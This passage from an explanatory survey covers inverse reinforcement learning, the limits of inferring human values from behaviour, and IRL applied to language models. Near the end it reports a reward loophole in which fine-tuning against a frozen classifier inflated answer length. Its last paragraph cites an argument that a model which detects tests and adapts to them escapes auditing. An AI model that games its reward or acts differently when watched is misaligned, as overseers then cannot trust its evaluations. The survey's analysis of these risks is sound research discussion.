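The good scores for biased demonstrators are also partly due to the task. An agent does well on these grids once it knows which square is best, and even a biased demonstrator usually ends up there. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues consider it a very strong assumption that people have the same biases across many tasks.

### Demonstrators with a known limit on their losses

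Another approach assumes only a limit on how much a demonstrator's biases reduce her return, without modelling the biases themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who watches one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, all with the same reward function. For each of the worse ones, the observer knows a number ξ such that her expected return from any state is at most ξ below the optimum. The paper's example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and beginners.

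The formula for the feasible reward set stays the same, with a value function V and penalties for actions the optimal demonstrator avoids. Each additional demonstrator limits those penalties, because the expected discounted total she incurs can't exceed her ξ. This limit is informative only if she behaves differently from the optimal demonstrator and ξ is small enough.

A suboptimal demonstrator can reveal information about the reward function that an optimal one couldn't. Suppose the first commuter is optimal and has a queue reward of −1, and a neighbour with the same reward function always takes the back streets. The table shows which queue rewards fit the observed behaviour if the reward is 1 for the office and 0 for the junction.

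| What the observer knows | Queue rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| The motorway driver is optimal | −1.5 or more |
| The same, and the back-street driver loses at most 0.2 | −1.5 to −0.89 |
| The motorway driver loses at most 0.1, and the back-street driver at most 0.2 | −1.81 to −0.89 |

With the neighbour's help, the observer finally learns that the commuter dislikes queues. If the commuter didn't mind them, taking the back streets would leave her neighbour 0.49 worse off.

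Poiani and colleagues also study how many observations it takes to estimate this smaller set with a generative model, where each observation includes one action from every demonstrator. They prove a lower bound showing that this is statistically harder than learning from a single optimal demonstrator. This is plausible because the observer now has to learn how often the worse demonstrators take each action, not only which actions they take. If the worse demonstrators are close enough to optimal, sampling every state and action equally often is the best possible strategy in the worst case.

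### No optimal demonstrator at all

Kim and colleagues develop the case in the last row of the table, where the observer doesn't know that any demonstrator is optimal. They scale the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, and they measure losses per step. They then keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator loses no more than her declared limit.

They prove that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out more rewards if her limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators have visited and α is the share of her discounted time that she spends on other pairs. One reward she rules out gives 1/Z to each pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but she loses α/Z, so it no longer fits if her limit is lower than that. With 100 visited pairs and a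 newcomer who spends a tenth of her time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.001. This is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards are also very small on this scale.

Another theorem bounds how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward function that still fits the demonstrations. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, this loss is at most the weighted average of their suboptimality limits plus the total difference between how often the mixture and the optimal policy visit each state-action pair. So two demonstrators who are each good at half of a job can together be nearly as informative as one who is good at all of it.

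The demonstrators don't have to be close to optimal, alone or as a mixture, if their limits are nearly exact and they differ enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward. The neighbour on the back streets actually loses 0.164. If the observer set her limit to that instead of 0.2, he would know that the queue reward is at most −1, which is its true value.

Maximum-entropy methods and methods that rank demonstrators can fail in problems where this approach succeeds. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which their own bound is arbitrarily small, while the reward from either other method makes the optimal policy lose at least a fixed amount. Maximum-entropy methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

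Both approaches require the declared limits to be true. If the observer thought that the neighbour lost at most 0.1, he would conclude that the queue reward was at most −1.19 and exclude the true value of −1. He couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because many rewards would still fit. A racing team can estimate a driver's losses from lap times, but only because it already knows that drivers want to go fast. The observer would have to know how much the commuter's neighbour loses by taking the back streets before he knew how either of them felt about queues. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that he can't get that figure from their behaviour alone.

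## What follows for learning human values from behaviour?

The limits on what behaviour can reveal matter most for an AI safety proposal that uses human behaviour as its main evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives three principles for designing machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be what people do. His reason is that people can't necessarily state their values, so programmers can't simply write them into the machine.

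### A machine that knows it is uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the game goes on.

The game corrects two flaws in running IRL on a person and giving the robot the resulting reward function. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward as its own would try to get itself coffee in the morning, whereas in the game it tries to get coffee for the person. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches teaches the robot poorly.

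In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started with every θ equally likely then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but a robot running ordinary IRL concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She is better off when the robot reaches this false conclusion than when it reaches the true one. So people who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason not to behave like the optimal demonstrator that most of the theorems assume.

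Such games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In the paper's larger games, the human still teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

A machine that represents its uncertainty can take account of what it doesn't know, although this doesn't make behaviour more informative. Suppose it is given the commuter's rewards for the office (1) and the junction (0), and starts by treating every queue reward from −3 to 3 as equally likely. However long it observes her, it can only rule out values below −1.5. Its average estimate rises from 0 to 0.75, although the true value is −1. When the council removes the traffic lights, a machine that planned with this average would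 keep her on the motorway, which is now the wrong choice for her. A machine that used all the remaining values could calculate a 17% chance that she would rather switch, and ask her before deciding. Both the average and the 17% depend on the starting range, and more observation would not correct a badly chosen range.

### The steps from a reward to a value

Even a cautious machine must infer what a person values from the fact that a reward makes her policy optimal, and each step of that inference needs its own support.

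| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The observer's states include everything she cares about | An assumption, which the data can sometimes contradict |
| She chooses well, or errs in a known way | An assumption that her behaviour alone can't establish |
| A reward computed from a finite sample makes her policy optimal | Komanduru and Honorio's theorem, for finitely many states, a known policy and a positive margin |
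| That reward is her own, up to harmless changes | Theorems that require more information, such as several environments |
| She will want the same things later | An assumption |
| The reward leads to good decisions in new situations | Theorems that require similar environments or sufficiently varied data |
| Whatever maximises the reward is what she values | A philosophical claim that no theorem supports |

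The bounds on the number of observed transitions concern only the third step. More data of the same kind don't help with the others.

Assuming that preferences are stable can lead an observer to a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose the commuter's queue reward is −1 in summer and −2 in winter, so she takes the motorway in summer and the back streets in winter. An observer who assumes a single fixed reward has to conclude that both routes are optimal, which is possible only if the queue reward is exactly −1.5. This estimate is much more precise than the one he got from the summer alone, but it is wrong in both seasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume stable preferences, since θ never changes during their game.

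The second step also covers what she believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result that is the reverse of IRL. If we know what a competent agent wants, we can infer from its behaviour how it thinks the world works. For an agent that pursues goals made of n successive subgoals, the error in each recovered transition probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So we can use behaviour to infer either goals or beliefs if we already know the other, but inferring both at once requires further assumptions.

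### Would unlimited data be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a post on the Alignment Forum that the main difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. In his "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we only have to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Sample complexity doesn't matter here because the table already contains all the behavioural data. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

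Christiano argues that IRL is a powerful method if the machine only has to match a human expert. To do better than the expert, it has to distinguish the expert's mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. A more accurate model of the behaviour doesn't help, since a perfect model reproduces the mistakes as well. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair", and he doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem supports him, because it shows that the behaviour doesn't determine the error model.

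One reply is that people's mistakes aren't arbitrary. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Their program can infer someone's goal even from a plan that failed.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to human biases in general. They recommend assuming resource rationality, which means that apparent biases are often sensible ways to use limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for example, saves the time and effort of planning. They suggest this assumption may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simple explanations can't remove.

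Assuming that a person uses her limited mental effort well probably removes only part of the ambiguity about her reward. The assumption counts against the explanation that she works hard to minimise her own reward, since that would be a bad use of effort. But if her reward is 1 for the actions she takes and 0 for all others, she needs almost no thought to act optimally. A limit on mental effort therefore favours this explanation unless the observer also restricts which rewards are possible.

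Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

### Do choices reveal values?

Even if we solved the problem of mistakes and knew what a person would choose if she reasoned well, we might not know what she values. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". If someone's choices obey certain axioms of rationality, a utility function can represent them, but that function may not measure what is good for her.

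In the Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists used people's choices to infer what Danes want from a car, then simulated how they would respond to other taxes. They also calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, while raising revenue and cutting emissions. The simulation needs only a reward that continues to predict choices under the new taxes. The claim that people would be better off also requires the reward to measure their welfare, and records of car purchases can't test whether it does.

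Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as a stand-in for values, even for someone who makes no mistakes. They point out that a reward for each state and action can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. As with the demonstrator who liked variety, the observer can add the relevant history to the state, but then he has many more states to learn about and must know in advance which parts of the past matter to the person he is observing.

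Their next objection, that some options are hard to compare, is more difficult to meet. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers security without political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as €100 more for moving, should settle the choice. If they are hard to compare, it may not. She still has to choose, and an observer who fits a reward function will read her decision as a preference or a tie. Adding states doesn't help, because any two totals of reward are either equal or unequal.

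They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these standards against each other where she can, and then decides. A ranking alone leaves out the standards, so it gives little guidance about options she has never considered. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as static and the same for everyone, even in frameworks meant to accommodate different values.

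Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. For a general assistant, they propose that the people it affects negotiate standards suited to its social role. This approach avoids treating every choice as evidence of a value, but to help its user, the assistant would still need to learn what that user wants.

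### When part of the reward is enough

Some uses of a reward function require knowing only part of it. A navigation app can plan the commuter's route in an unchanged town with any reward under which the motorway is strictly best. After the council removes the traffic lights, planning her route requires knowing only whether her queue reward is above or below −0.72. To weigh her time in queues against another driver's, the council would need a common scale for both drivers' rewards, and optimal behaviour doesn't determine even one person's scale.

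Bergerault and colleagues use this idea to define success. In their games between a leader and a follower, they look for a reward that roughly preserves how the follower would respond to any strategy of the leader, instead of the follower's exact reward.

The reply works well when we can list the decisions in advance and check that every reward compatible with the observed behaviour leads to an acceptable choice. It helps much less when a machine will act on someone's behalf in situations nobody has anticipated, because we then don't know which differences between rewards will matter.

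### What other evidence adds

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that some choices reveal far more about a person's preferences than others. Its example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

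If tests always settled the diagnosis, q would be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then make the same decisions, and no number of cases would reveal c. When q varies, the observer can look for the point at which she starts treating. To find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, he needs

m ≥ log(2/δ)/(pε)

cases, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. His estimate lies between the highest q she left untreated and the lowest q she treated. It can be wrong by more than ε only if no patient fell within ε of c on one of the two sides. For each side, the probability of this is at most exp(−pεm), and adding the two gives the formula.

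If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 cases are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes ten times as many cases, whereas doing the same for a frequency takes a hundred times as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number of cases needed by more than a constant factor.

Uncertainty helps because it allows the odds to vary. The commuter takes the same risk every morning, so it puts only one limit on her queue reward, whereas the doctor faces a different risk with each patient.

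Some systematic mistakes do little harm. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same formula applies with p calculated from those two measurements. If he doesn't know which information she ignores, the number of cases he needs grows with 1/ε², and the result requires an extra technical condition. If he knows only that her decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data don't determine c. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that he knows how the patients' symptoms relate to heart attacks, and that she minimises expected cost, which people often don't do.

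An experimenter who could choose the cases would need only four, by always picking the middle of the remaining range. In practice, the experimenter would have to describe imaginary patients, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a described case differently from one they experience.

Other evidence can also help recover the commuter's reward function. The table adds one piece of evidence at a time, assuming that she is honest and chooses well, and that the office is worth 1 and the junction 0.

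| Evidence | Queue rewards that still fit |
|---|---|
| She takes the motorway every morning | −1.5 or more |
| Comparison: she would rather spend a step at the junction than in the queue | −1.5 to 0 |
| Correction: with the back streets at 0.6, she overrules a machine that chose the motorway | −1.5 to −0.72 |
| Experiment: with the back streets at 0.55, she stays on the motorway | −1.08 to −0.72 |

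A person's answer to a single question about queues rules out values that years of watching her could not. A correction has the further advantage of coming when the machine's error matters. Not correcting the machine is informative too, but only if she would have noticed an error and objected.

Stated reasons add a different kind of information. If she mentions that she avoids the back streets because children play there, the observer learns that his states leave something out, which he could not have learned from any row in the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could help machines interpret such reasons, because they have learned how people use words such as "helpful" or "fair". But a stated reason may be an excuse, so the observer also needs a model of when people give honest reasons.

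The same is true of comparisons and corrections, which can be careless or biased. Christiano's table of everything a person would do already includes her answers to every question. So learning from these sources is much faster than learning from passive observation, but it still requires assumptions about how her words and actions relate to what she wants.

### Training language models from demonstrations

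Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models. When a language model chooses a word, that word is simply added to the text, so nobody has to estimate transition probabilities. This removes the difficulty behind the largest sample bounds, but different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that IRL should generalise better, because the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length.

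Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) test a method called PARED in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. PARED describes each answer by eight features, including its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and an answer earns more reward the more it resembles a demonstration. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

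| Training of a small Qwen model | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward did better than copying the demonstrations when there were few of them and worse when there were many. Combining the two methods worked best. In a second model family, the combination also beat fine-tuning alone (61.8% to 50.1%), but training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings after fine-tuning did better still (75.9%).

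Freezing the classifier can leave a loophole in the reward. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after its first fit, longer answers earned more reward, and fine-tuning raised the model's average answer length from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words). The demonstrations averaged 532. The success rate fell from 85.8% to 58.1%. By then the frozen reward nearly always ranked the model's answers above the demonstrations, so it was not a compatible reward. The classifier had learned to separate the demonstrations from the model's earlier answers, but the demonstrations are optimal only if no answer the model could give scores higher. Updating the classifier adds the model's new answers to the comparison, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm adds a new policy in each round. Updating mattered much less when Wiliński and colleagues left length out of the features. The success rate after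 fine-tuning was then 84.6% with updating and 83.7% without.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than from people, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are therefore evidence about IRL as a training method, not about learning human values. The classifier's signal also weakens as the model grows more like the demonstrations, which makes the final reward a poor record of what the demonstrator wanted.

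### Recovering what a language model was trained to do

IRL can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and try to recover its training objective. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's judgements of answers, and further training raises the language model's reward. A penalty, with weight β, keeps the new model π close to the original model π₀. If training reaches its optimum, the reward for answer o to prompt p is

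r(p, o) = β log(π(o | p)/π₀(o | p)) + f(p),

where f can be any function of the prompt. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, with the original model as the starting point. An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could calculate such a reward directly, but it would only restate how training had changed the answers. To describe the objective more briefly, or predict behaviour elsewhere, he has to restrict the form of the reward.

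Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small models they had trained to avoid toxic language, using an automatic classifier to supply the reward. They compared non-toxic answers the models gave after training with toxic ones from before it, and looked for a reward that separated the two by a wide margin. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because the examples had already been chosen to differ in toxicity. The recovered rewards also classified sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it.

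Sixty passes of training produced 60 different rewards. Eight performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. As with the SVM's solutions in the two-state example, the difference matters only if it is possible to opt out, such as by staying silent for a reward of 0. A single classifier supplied the reward in this experiment, so the variety in the results can't have come from differences between people. Joselowitz and colleagues, however, see the variety as a strength that reflects differences in human preferences.

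Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards and update it in five rounds, each with new data. They then train the original model with the average reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With rewards from later rounds, it reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained with the true reward. Training on an under-determined reward can therefore visibly damage a model's output, and more data can help.

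Bou and colleagues also report that updating in rounds leaves much less ambiguity than a single round of inference. Their measure, the logarithm of the distribution's volume, falls from −196 to −897 for a model with about a billion parameters. But this reduction is spread across 2,048 weights, one for each of the model's internal features, so the typical variance of a weight falls by only about 29%. The measure also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so it can't detect ambiguity about anything the features leave out.

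*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends finding every reward that fits the observed behaviour, rather than settling on one, and using that set to limit the probability of harmful actions in new conditions.

Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual identifiability results no longer apply to a model that detects tests and adapts to them. Tests then cover only the states that the model classifies as tests. Its behaviour in those states puts no limit on what it would do in other states, unless the auditor assumes that its reward is the same in both.
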